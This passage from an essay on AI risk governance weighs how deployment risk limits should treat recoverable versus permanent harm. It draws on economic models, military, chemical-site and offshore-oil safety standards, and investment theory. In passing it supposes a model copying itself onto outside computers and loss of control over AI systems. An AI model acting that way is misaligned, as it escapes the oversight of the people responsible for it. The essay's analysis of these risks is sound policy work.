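Here μ is the current probability that the technology will lead to a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. η is close to what earlier sections called the non-recovery probability. If η were zero, the right-hand side would be zero and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was any better than the old one.

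Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector using the new technology is stuck with it. A sector that has switched therefore starts with about a 0.5% chance per year of being caught in an irreversible disaster. They set the damage at one to five times the sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old at 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption in this model because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, which makes being stuck with it worse.

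Adoption is slow in the model partly because the planner learns slowly, from years passing without a disaster. Updating the initial 20% probability with Bayes' rule lowers it to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely. They concede in their conclusion that early adoption might teach something, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

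*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) tests that possibility with a model. It distinguishes "lab learning", which needs no adoption, from learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses AI. If adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt faster. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 in each, with no discounting. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 30% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, so they continue in the second period only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 0.7. They should adopt, although they would refuse if nothing could be learned.

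If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists adopt more cautiously and can make pessimists adopt more. With the same benefit and damage, an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 20% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but with learning should adopt about two-thirds of the way in the first period. A pessimist who puts it at 27% would not adopt AI at all without learning, but with it should adopt a little under half of the way. If the learning happens in the lab instead, irreversibility never speeds adoption. It delays the optimist and leaves the pessimist's decision unchanged.

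Gans shows that the case for caution about irreversible steps depends on where the information comes from, which may differ from one harm to another. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work by the journal that published it, Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems right, because these harms depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. It is much less clear that society should release a model to find out whether it helps terrorists make a pathogen.

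Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to adoption, so a developer can learn from a small trial while risking little damage. In the first example, suppose the developer can learn only from use and releases its system to a tenth of its customers for one period. If the loss shrinks in proportion, the trial is worth 1 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.5, compared with 5 for full deployment. If even a small release can cause the whole loss of 150, the trial is worth 1 + 9 − 15 = −5, and the developer would do better never to deploy. The loss would probably shrink in proportion for a chatbot that weakens students' writing. A small release may be enough to cause the whole loss if the model could copy itself onto outside computers or thieves could steal its files.

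Safety researchers may also learn much more from waiting at some times than at others. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He assumes that safety researchers make only moderate progress until they have the finished system to study, then very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by a long slowdown. If these assumptions are roughly right, researchers would learn more from a year's delay between building a system and deploying it than from a year's delay before building it.

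In the model in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the scale of a technology can only go up, and the regulator learns both as the scale rises and as time passes. These two kinds of learning can depend on each other, because some side effects may become visible only when a technology has been at a certain scale for long enough. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator sets according to what it has learned.

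Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning privately, or how much more willing it is to gamble than society is. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, society is at least as well off on average as if the regulator had chosen the pace itself. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap halfway through. Slower scaling also gives people time to develop defences, a benefit that doesn't depend on learning. The regulator still needs an initial estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight. Because every increase in scale is irreversible in their model, the cap can't be used to work out how much stricter to be with one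 harm than with another.

### When the first failure is final

People can also learn from accidents, if they survive them. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused deaths, though the number is disputed. The experts had made a terrible mistake, but people were still alive to correct the calculations.

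A large enough permanent disaster leaves no opportunity to correct the risk limit afterwards, and a clean record beforehand is poor evidence that the limit was right. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly probability of such a disaster at 1 in 10,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster is still about 90%, compared with 99.9% if the estimate were correct. A decade without a disaster is likely either way, so the developer could easily take it as confirmation of the estimate.

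Recoverable accidents can also take years to appear, but the first one reveals the error. Stelling and colleagues noted that aviation became safer this way. Accidents also expose biased estimates.

A recoverable disaster can teach a lesson that helps prevent later ones. Assessors normally leave out this partial benefit, which is a reason for a premium on permanent harm even when the two harms are equally large. Under a rule that caps expected harm, a recoverable disaster of size S with a lesson worth L should count as S − L, so the premium ratio is S ÷ (S − L). The ratio is about 1.1 if the lesson is worth a tenth of the harm, and 2 if the lesson is likely enough to prevent a second disaster that it is worth half the harm. A ratio of 100 would require the lesson to be worth 99% of the harm, which is hard to believe of a disaster that killed millions. The argument therefore supports a modest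 premium, and it is strongest where developers expect to repeat the same kind of decision many times.

### Does a premium count the same thing twice?

The loss of 150 in the two-period example is ten times the loss of 15, so much of the difference between the permanent and recoverable cases comes from size. To check how much of the difference size doesn't explain, the table replaces the 10% chance of danger with an unknown probability and gives the highest probability at which deploying now is still the best choice.

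| Options that the developer considers | Permanent loss of 150 | Loss of 15, then withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now or never | 13.3% | 80% |
| Deploy now, or wait one period and learn the truth | 7.1% | 66.7% |

These percentages are very high because the invented earnings are large compared with the losses, so the comparison between them matters more than their level. When the developer takes waiting into account, it tolerates the recoverable loss at about 9.3 times the probability of the permanent one. The permanent loss is ten times as large, so the ratio adjusted for size is about 0.93, which leaves no premium.

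Double counting is a serious objection to an irreversibility premium. If assessors have included everything people could do after deployment in their estimate of each harm, and have also compared deployment with waiting, they have already counted the value of flexibility. Adding a premium for flexibility would count it again.

But risk limits don't usually work like that. A developer can meet one without considering what it would learn in another six months. The first row of the table shows the limits a rule-maker would set by comparing deployment only with never deploying. Both are too lenient. Correcting them means cutting the limit for the recoverable loss by a sixth and the limit for the permanent loss by nearly half, so the permanent limit has to be tightened by a factor about 1.6 times as large. A premium of that size would correct a rule that ignores waiting. The right premium depends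 on the earnings, the losses and how much the developer could learn, and economists who study business investment have developed multiples for similar problems.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, similarly describes a precautionary principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. If no new information is coming, or if the rule already accounts for it, society gains nothing from the extra premium.

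### Precaution can be irreversible too

The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. If a government makes an industry buy specialised equipment with no other use, the industry can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The principle Sunstein describes needs the same caution, because there may be irreversible harms on every side of a decision, including some caused by regulation. Delaying the release of an AI system could mean that a patient dies before a treatment arrives, or that a less careful competitor sets the standard.

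Quasi-option value can account for permanent losses caused by waiting, as long as assessors apply it to both choices. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 4 more than deploying, even after subtracting the lost earnings from the first period. If waiting also caused a separate permanent loss worth more than 4, the developer should deploy now. Waiting often has the advantage that the developer can still deploy later, whereas deployment may be impossible to reverse. This advantage does not help people who suffer a permanent loss during the delay.

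Bostrom makes the strongest case that delaying superintelligence would cause large losses. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that he thinks superintelligence could cure or prevent, so about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for a fatal illness. Waiting may bring a safer method, but the illness continues in the meantime.

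Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. This result concerns only average lifespan under these assumptions, and he goes on to more realistic models. The limit is also very sensitive to the assumed benefit, and would fall to about 33% if success added only 20 years of life.

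When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longer if the initial risk is very high, and shorter if safety research is so slow that waiting achieves little. People who discount the future or dislike gambling with their lives should generally wait longer, though discounting can favour an earlier launch when life afterwards would be much better. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He therefore accepts the basic reasoning behind quasi-option value, and disagrees with people who want a long halt mostly about how quickly the useful information would run out.

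The argument depends heavily on its assumptions about the benefits. Delay causes a death only if the AI system would have prevented it. The superintelligence that Bostrom imagines may prevent such deaths, but he says himself that medical advances from slightly weaker systems would have to go through clinical trials and take time to reach large numbers of people. Delaying an ordinary model release by a few months would probably cause a tiny fraction of 170,000 deaths a day.

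Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, human extinction is the early death of about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had set aside an analysis based on minimising existential risk, and that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the accelerationism he found in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's models generally favour an earlier launch for older people, but Häggström, who is 58, wrote that he was concerned about being killed by AI before he reached 65.

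This dispute is partly about whether individuals, or only societies, can suffer permanent harm. Under the definition used so far, deaths during a delay are recoverable harm because the surviving society carries on, while extinction is permanent. A premium for permanent harm would then count against launching but not against waiting. Somebody who cares only about the people now alive could object that dying during the delay is as final for each person as dying in an extinction. A defender of the premium would have to reply that the end of a society is worse than the deaths of its members, and the economics of waiting cannot settle that question of values.

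## How would separate limits for recoverable and permanent harm work?

A developer sorts the possible outcomes of a release into recoverable and permanent harm, estimates the probability of each, and checks each probability against its own limit. The release has to meet both limits, so a low probability of recoverable harm can't make up for too high a probability of permanent harm.

In the invented case, the release adds a 4 in 100,000 chance of a recoverable disaster and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally large permanent one. Suppose the company replaces its single limit with two, accepting at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of the recoverable disaster and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of the permanent one. The release meets the first limit, with a recoverable risk at 40% of the maximum, but fails the second because its permanent risk is ten times the maximum.

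These limits give a premium ratio of 100. The value of flexibility or of learning from disasters seems to justify a far lower ratio, since most examples in the previous section produced ratios of 1 to 2. At a ratio of 2, the company would tolerate a 5 in 100,000 chance of the permanent disaster and the release would pass, as it would at any ratio up to 10. A company that wants a ratio of 100 needs another reason, such as a suspicion that its estimates for permanent disasters are much too low.

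The company could meet the limits in two ways. It could make any disaster ten times less likely, which would cut the total probability from 5 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000,000 and the permanent part to 1 in 1,000,000. Or it could keep the total the same and cut the chance that a disaster would be permanent from 20% to 2%, perhaps by paying for vaccine stockpiles or for manual controls that keep a power grid running without computers. Under the old single limit, better preparation for recovery would not have helped the release qualify.

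Separate limits can also give odd results. A release with a 99 in 1,000,000 chance of the recoverable disaster and a 0.9 in 1,000,000 chance of the permanent one would pass. A release with no recoverable risk and a 1.1 in 1,000,000 chance of the permanent disaster would fail, although it is about 90 times less likely to cause either disaster. A rule-maker who wants a firm ceiling on permanent harm has to accept some results like this.

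### Reversibility as a category of severity

Engineers who build equipment for the US military already sort some harms by whether they are reversible. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has four categories of severity. Irreversible significant damage to the environment is in the worst category, Catastrophic, along with a death or a loss of $10 million or more. Reversible significant damage is one category lower, in Critical, along with losses of $1 million to $10 million. Engineers combine the severity category with a probability level to get a risk level.

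| Probability of the accident | Irreversible significant damage | Reversible significant damage |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable | High | High |
| Occasional | High | Serious |
| Remote | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium |

Irreversibility changes the rating only in the middle of the table. Reversible and irreversible damage get the same rating at the "Improbable" level, which generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A developer would hope to keep the probability of a permanent AI disaster in that range.

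An official can accept a risk with any of these ratings, but must do so before the equipment exposes people or the environment to it. For a Serious or High risk, a representative of the users must also formally agree. For a remote accident, the representative therefore has to agree only if the damage would be irreversible.

The categories also cover reversible moderate damage but not irreversible moderate damage, so an engineer who expects a small patch of ground to stay poisoned permanently has no obvious category for it. Permanent harms are not always in the top category either, since a permanent partial disability counts only as Critical. The scale would be of little use for frontier AI in any case, because Catastrophic starts at a single death. Nearly every disaster that developers plan for would be in that category, whether or not society could recover.

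### Limits that tighten as recovery gets slower

British chemical sites classify environmental harm by how long recovery takes, instead of by a yes-or-no test of whether it is permanent. CDOIF's *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments* is guidance from a forum of companies, trade unions and regulators, for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Although the guidance is voluntary, *Addressing the Challenges of Applying the CDOIF Guideline for Environmental Risk Tolerability* (Nicholls and Ritchie, 2018) reported that it had become the regulator's preferred method.

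An operator rates the damage from an accident from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for duration. An accident with the lowest rating on either scale doesn't count as major. The other ratings combine into four levels, A to D, each with a yearly frequency above which the risk is intolerable and a much lower one below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

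Suppose an accident would contaminate 50 hectares so badly that the public could not go there. The limits depend on how long the land would take to recover without help.

| Recovery time | Level | Intolerable above, per year | Broadly acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 20 years | B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 50 years | C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

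Part of this tightening could be a premium. Contamination lasting 50 years persists about 17 times as long as contamination lasting three, but its limit is 100 times lower. If harm grows in proportion to duration, duration accounts for all but a factor of about 6. That factor depends on which durations one compares, because land that takes 19 years to recover has the same limit as land that takes four. CDOIF does not present the difference as a premium. Its working group chose the durations by discussion and expert judgement, and each level is ten times stricter than the one before.

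The British treatment of historic buildings is closer to a separate limit for permanent harm. If an accident costs a building of the highest grade its protected status, but repairs taking more than three years can restore that status, the intolerable frequency is 1 in 100 a year. If the building is destroyed and cannot be rebuilt, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 100,000 for a World Heritage Site. The hundredfold difference between repairable damage and total loss matches the invented case, but total loss is also a larger harm, so the premium ratio must be lower than 100.

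The scale also has no level above D, so contamination of more than 1,000 hectares is rated D whether it lasts 21 years or forever. An AI developer that copied the scale would have the same limit for human extinction as for a disaster from which a country recovers in 60 years.

Norwegian offshore companies went further and tied the tolerated frequency to recovery time by a formula. SINTEF's *Barriers to prevent and limit acute releases to sea*, from a Norwegian research institute, describes the industry's MIRA method, which was then more than ten years old. A company first decides what share of the time it will tolerate the environment being in a damaged state. SINTEF found that companies had generally chosen 5%. If a certain kind of spill happens f times a year and each spill does damage for T years, the environment is in a damaged state for about f × T of the time, as long as spills are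 rare. The tolerated frequency is therefore

f ≤ s ÷ T

where s is the tolerated share. At 5%, companies may cause damage that lasts a year at most once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The limits in MIRA's worked example, for a whole region, follow the formula closely until the last class.

| Recovery time | Tolerated frequency per year | Recovery time that gives this limit at 5% |
|---|---|---|
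| About 1 month to 1 year | 0.05 | 1 year |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.017 | 3 years |
| 3 to 10 years | 0.005 | 10 years |
| More than 10 years | 0.001 | 50 years |

### From a graded limit to a prohibition

Applied directly, the formula allows 0.005 spills a year if recovery takes ten years and 0.00005, or one spill in 20,000 years, if it takes a thousand. As the recovery time grows without bound, the tolerated frequency falls to zero, so the formula forbids permanent harm. The Norwegian table avoids this result because its last class has no upper end. A spill that did permanent damage would have the same limit as one that did damage for 50 years, 0.001 a year.

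The formula prohibits permanent harm without using an irreversibility premium. It caps the expected number of damaged years, so damage that lasts twice as long has half the limit, and the premium ratio is 1 for any two temporary harms. The limit for permanent harm is zero only because the formula counts every year equally and assumes an endless future.

That makes the prohibition less robust than it looks. If a company discounts later years at 4%, permanent damage counts as 25 years of damage and the limit is 0.002 a year, which is looser than the Norwegian table. At 1% the limit is 0.0005. If the company instead counts damage over a fixed period of a thousand years, the limit is 0.00005. Discounting and fixed periods both need a defence, but so does counting every future year equally. It is also impossible to demonstrate compliance with a limit of exactly zero, so a developer that took the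 formula literally could never release a model with any conceivable route to permanent harm.

The Norwegian experience suggests that separate limits can exist for years without changing much. The strictest limit in the worked example, for damage lasting more than ten years, was 2.5 in 100,000 for each drilling operation. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil from a well, occurred in about 29 in 100,000 exploration wells. A company therefore had to show only that no more than one blowout in 12 would do such lasting damage, and newer statistics loosened that to one in six. In one analysis the estimated risk was less than 1% of the limit. SINTEF concluded that the limits were too loose to encourage companies to keep improving. The companies had set the limits themselves, although meeting them easily may just mean that the risk was low.

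### Separate tracks for AI harms

A regulator can also use classes of harm to decide what type of safeguard to require. *Beyond Remediation*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a four-track system of this kind for AI, with a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" beyond which regulators would no longer rely mainly on repairing harm afterwards. In the paper, harm is "effectively irreversible" if nobody could feasibly restore a functionally equivalent state within the period that matters for governance.

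| Type of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| Harm from an AI product that people can put right | Ordinary remedies after the event |
| Irreversible harm from a product, confined to a few people or one place | Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless |
| Irreversible harm from a product that spreads through society | Safeguards in the design of the system |
| Job losses because AI does the work it was meant to do | Economic policy to help workers through the change |

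The proposal's main examples are misinformation, defamation and job losses. For harm that spreads through society, it calls for four design measures:

- human oversight that leaves a record
- limits on how uncertain a system may be in certain decisions, which auditors can check
- interfaces that slow users down before they rely on a claim
- tools for tracing where content came from

The distinction between local and systemic harm is also useful for catastrophic risks. A person whose reputation never recovers has suffered a permanent loss, but society carries on and a court can award compensation. After human extinction, nobody could sue or pay damages, so liability could only work as a deterrent beforehand. This is a reason to require safeguards in advance against permanent disasters, in addition to any limit on their probability.

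The tracks would not replace such a limit, because a company could adopt all four design measures and still not know how much remaining risk was acceptable. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 would also be hard to apply to irreversible harm as defined. Harm might count as irreversible if it could not be repaired within the period that matters for governance, perhaps only a decade or two, so the class would include many harms that a later generation could repair. The developer of a popular chatbot would struggle to show that its chance of contributing to lasting misinformation was as low as 1 in 1,000,000. One release could also fall on several tracks at once, because the same model might write libel and help to cause a pandemic.

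### The cliff between the classes

Suppose a company defines permanent harm as harm that takes more than 50 years to recover from, and sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for recoverable harm and 1 in 1,000,000 for permanent harm. A disaster with a 51-year recovery would then have a limit 100 times stricter than an almost identical one with a 49-year recovery, so the company would have a strong incentive to lower its recovery estimates to under 50 years. The British guidance has smaller jumps because it spreads the hundredfold drop over two steps.

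Permanent harm is defined as harm that no available effort can undo, so the definition does not depend on a particular number of years. Assessors must still classify each disaster as recoverable or permanent, and they will seldom be certain. How they handle that uncertainty can by itself decide the result, as in the invented case, where the probability of non-recovery is 20%.

| How the company sorts the disaster | Recoverable risk | Permanent risk | Result |
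|---|---|---|---|
| By its most likely outcome | 5 in 100,000 | None | Passes |
| By dividing the probability between the outcomes | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Fails, at 10 times the permanent limit |
| By its worst credible outcome | None | 5 in 100,000 | Fails, at 50 times the permanent limit |

British operators use the worst credible outcome to decide which limit applies. This is a sensible precaution for screening, but for AI it would put nearly everything in the permanent class, since somebody can usually imagine a way for a large disaster to become permanent. Sorting by the most likely outcome is much worse, because a company could then run a large risk of permanent harm as long as recovery was slightly more likely in each case.

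Dividing the probability is the best of the three, but it requires precise estimates. This release would pass if the non-recovery probability were 2% and fail if it were 3%. Any release that used its whole allowance for recoverable harm would need a non-recovery probability of about 1%, so assessors would have to show that society recovers from this kind of disaster about 99 times in 100. That would be hard to show with the available evidence.

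A graded limit removes the cliff. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Guidance on environmental risk analyses using ERA Acute* (2020) describes a newer method that measures damage as the share of a population lost, added up over the years until it recovers. If a spill kills 10% of a population, which then recovers steadily over 20 years, the damage equals the loss of the whole population for one year. If recovery takes 21 years, the damage is 5% greater, and a limit based on this measure would tighten by about the same amount. In practice, companies still group the results into categories. A graded measure also brings back the earlier problem, because the damage from a permanent loss adds up without end. A rule-maker must either accept a cliff somewhere or decide how many future years to count.

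### What counts as recovery

Assessors can agree about everything that happens after an accident and still disagree about when recovery is complete. British operators treat an ecosystem as recovered once more than 80% of the damage is gone, while the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association requires a population to return to 99% of its earlier level.

The two tests can give very different recovery times. Suppose a spill kills half the national population of a seabird, and the shortfall then shrinks by 10% a year. The population would meet the British test after about 15 years and the Norwegian one after about 37. Under the British scale for harm to a species, using a recovery time of 37 years instead of 15 would cut the limit for the same spill to a tenth.

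It also matters whether recovery includes human help. Under CDOIF, operators assume no clean-up when they choose the limit, but may count it later when they estimate the risk that remains with their safeguards in place. An AI developer can't copy this exactly, because recovery from a blackout or a pandemic depends mostly on people. But it could leave out its own emergency plans when it classifies a disaster, and count them only after testing them.

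A society's former condition is harder to define than a seabird colony's. A country might regain its income within ten years of a disaster but never regain its elected government. CDOIF has a reasonable rule for a similar problem. Water often becomes clean before the wildlife returns, so operators have to use the longer recovery time. The equivalent for AI would be to judge a country's recovery by the important institution that takes longest to recover, although people would argue about which institutions are important.

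SINTEF saw two practical problems with using recovery time in Norway. Biologists understood the measure, but engineers and technicians found it vague. Recovery also comes at the end of the chain of events, so estimates depend on the weather, the currents, the clean-up and the number of animals in the area, which adds major uncertainty. Analysts spent most of their effort on modelling what would happen after a spill, and the limits gave companies little reason to improve the equipment that prevents one, although Norwegian regulators want companies to put prevention first.

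AI developers could easily do the same. Halving the probability that a model helps someone start a pandemic takes engineering work, but lowering the estimated probability of non-recovery from 20% to 2% might take only a more optimistic report. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers* that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Two honest teams could therefore reach very different estimates of the chance of recovery, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether an optimistic estimate was honest.

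### Permanent harm spread over many scenarios

The strictness of a limit on permanent harm depends on whether it applies to each scenario or to all scenarios combined. Suppose the company applies its limit of 1 in 1,000,000 to each scenario separately, and its assessors list 20 ways the release might lead to a permanent disaster, each with a probability of 5 in 10,000,000. Each scenario passes at half the limit, but together they add up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. This can happen without dishonesty, because more thorough assessors naturally describe more scenarios, each narrower and less likely.

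CDOIF offers operators two ways to handle this. They can add up the frequencies of all the independent accident scenarios that could harm the same part of the environment, and compare the total with the limit. Or they can divide the limit among the scenarios, which is easier for managers who each run one part of a site. With 20 scenarios, each would have a limit of 1 in 20,000,000. Operators who divide the limit must check at the end that they counted the scenarios correctly, and they can give one scenario a larger share if the others turn out to need less.

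Neither method accounts for scenarios that the assessors have discarded. British operators, for example, consider only credible accidents. If an AI developer dropped every scenario with a probability below 1 in 10,000,000, a hundred scenarios just under that threshold could have a combined probability of about 1 in 100,000. A developer can reduce the problem by grouping scenarios before discarding any, and by reserving part of the limit for scenarios nobody has thought of.

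Harm can also add up across classes. MIRA applies the 5% tolerance separately to each of its four classes of recovery time. SINTEF calculated that a company could use the whole allowance in every class and leave the environment damaged for close to 19% of the time, and noted that the industry's guideline did not mention this. The British limits avoid the problem because each one covers accidents at its level or worse. An AI developer could do the same by applying the 1 in 10,000 limit to all disasters, including permanent ones, and the 1 in 1,000,000 limit to permanent ones. With two classes and a ratio of 100, this lowers the total allowed risk by only 1%, but it would matter more with a lower ratio or more classes.

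A company should also set a single permanent-harm limit for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control combined, because a full limit for each would allow three times the risk. Risk also adds up across releases. If a company releases a new version every month and each uses the full 1 in 1,000,000, the year's releases together carry a risk of about 12 in 1,000,000. A yearly limit for the whole company would prevent this, but the company would need a way to estimate how much risk each update adds to the models already in use.

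### Several developers sharing one limit

Even a limit for each company doesn't cap the combined risk from all companies. If five developers each make four releases a year, and every release uses its full allowance, the chance of a permanent disaster is about 20 in 1,000,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 over 50 years. If they also used their full allowance for recoverable harm, they could cause a recoverable disaster about once every 500 years. That would be terrible for the people affected, but society would have time to recover before the next one. The risk of a permanent disaster also builds up over time, but society could not recover from even one.

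Norwegian companies were supposed to deal with this by dividing up a limit for the whole region. MIRA's example assumes two fields in a region, two facilities in each field and ten operations a year at each facility. For damage lasting more than ten years, the yearly limit is 1 in 1,000 for the region, 1 in 2,000 for a field and 1 in 4,000 for a facility, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for each operation. By the same method, a worldwide limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year for permanent AI disasters would leave 1 in 20,000,000 for each of the 20 releases.

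SINTEF found the principle hard to apply. A newcomer to a busy area faces a stricter limit than the first company there, unless the older facilities have to tighten theirs every time a new one is built. It is also unclear whether a very profitable field should have a larger share. The companies mostly avoided these questions by copying the figures from the worked example, whatever the real level of activity in their region.

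AI companies would have much the same argument. Older companies would want to keep their shares, newcomers would object that the limit protected incumbents, companies that thought their models especially beneficial would ask for more, and somebody would have to settle the dispute. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety, says that each company sets its own acceptance criteria under Norwegian rules. SINTEF reported that the companies wanted the authorities to do more. If AI companies also set their own limits, each could reasonably believe that it had been strict while the total kept growing.

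Under the British guidance, an operator includes a neighbouring site's accidents in its risk calculation only if they could set off or worsen an accident at its own site. Ignoring other accidents is tolerable when each site threatens a different stretch of river and the river eventually recovers. The regulator also expects operators to review their own risks after an accident elsewhere damages a protected habitat that their own sites could also affect. With human extinction, every developer threatens the same people, and nobody would be left to carry out such a review.

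Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while most discussion is about how each company manages its own. They add that it is hard to work out how much each system contributes to the total. Some of the risk may not belong to any one company, because systems from different developers could interact in ways that neither developer foresaw. Both companies might leave such an accident out of their estimates, even if each had added up its own scenarios correctly.

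## How would a weight on permanent harm work, and what would set its size?

A company that puts a weight, w, on permanent harm can keep a single risk limit. It may go ahead only if

probability of recoverable harm + w × probability of permanent harm ≤ limit

In the invented case, where the two probabilities are 4 and 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 10 in 100,000, a weight of 5 on permanent harm gives 4 + 5 = 9 in 100,000, so the release passes. A weight of 10 gives 4 + 10 = 14 in 100,000, so it fails. The release passes at any weight up to 6. Two regulators could agree on both probabilities and still reach opposite decisions because one chose a weight of 5 and the other chose 10.

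Separate limits with a ratio of 10 would have allowed this release, because its permanent risk is exactly a tenth of the ordinary limit. The weighted rule rejects it at the same ratio because the recoverable risk uses 40% of the shared allowance.

A company that failed at a weight of 10 could lower its weighted total from 14 to 10 in several ways. It could eliminate the recoverable risk, or cut the permanent risk from 1 to 0.6 in 100,000. It could also keep the total chance of disaster at 5 in 100,000 and lower the chance that a disaster is permanent from 20% to about 11%.

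AI developers have not published a weight, so a rule-maker would have to borrow one, possibly from investment theory, industrial safety or the economics of growth.

### The investment multiple

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains why the investment rule taught in business schools is wrong when a firm can't get its money back and could have waited. The rule is to invest if the expected benefits, in today's money, are at least as large as the cost. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth $1,100, a gain of $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect a gain of $386 in today's money, so it should wait.

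The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, which means the factory must be worth at least 1.7 times its cost. This ratio is the investment multiple. If the firm could sell the factory for what it paid, the multiple would be 1, so the multiple measures the effect of irreversibility.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a more general problem, in which benefits and costs change unpredictably all the time and the firm can invest whenever it likes. They found that with quite ordinary assumptions it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Pindyck works through a version in which the cost, I, stays fixed and only the project's value, V, changes. Dixit and Pindyck's later textbook made this version standard. It needs three numbers:

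- r, the interest rate on a safe investment
- δ, the payout rate, which is the share of the project's value that its owner receives each year and a waiting firm gives up
- σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value

The opportunity to invest has a value of its own, because the firm can use it later or not at all. In the model this value is a × V^b, where a is a constant. The number b says how strongly the opportunity responds to the project, so if V rises by 1%, the opportunity's value rises by about b%. A hedged holding of the opportunity must earn the safe interest rate, like any other riskless investment, and this fixes b as the positive solution of

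½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

The firm invests when V reaches a trigger value, V\*. Two conditions hold there. The opportunity must be worth exactly what the firm gains by using it, V\* − I. An extra dollar on the project must also add exactly a dollar to the opportunity, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. The second condition makes the opportunity worth V\* ÷ b. Putting that into the first gives V\* ÷ b = V\* − I, and therefore

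V\* = b/(b − 1) × I

Pindyck sets r and δ at 4%. The equation for b then shortens to b(b − 1) = 2r ÷ σ², which gives these multiples:

| Volatility | b | Multiple, b/(b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 3.7 |

More volatile projects need larger multiples because the firm has more to learn by waiting. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects. A higher payout rate lowers the multiple because the firm gives up more income while it waits. At a volatility of 20%, raising the payout rate from 4% to 8% lowers the multiple from 2 to 1.4. An AI system that would bring large benefits immediately should therefore have a smaller multiple than one whose benefits will mostly still be available next year.

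A rule-maker would turn the multiple into a weight by treating expected permanent harm as the sunk cost and counting it two to four times, while counting recoverable harm once. The hypothetical release would score 6 in 100,000 at a weight of 2 and 7.7 in 100,000 at a weight of 3.7, and would pass at both weights.

### Why the multiple fits a catastrophe badly

The firm in Pindyck's model knows exactly what its investment will cost but not what it will earn. An AI developer can forecast its revenue tolerably well, but the harm it causes will almost certainly be zero and could be enormous. The firm benefits from waiting because it can see the price fall before it has spent anything, whereas the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe might not change until the catastrophe happens.

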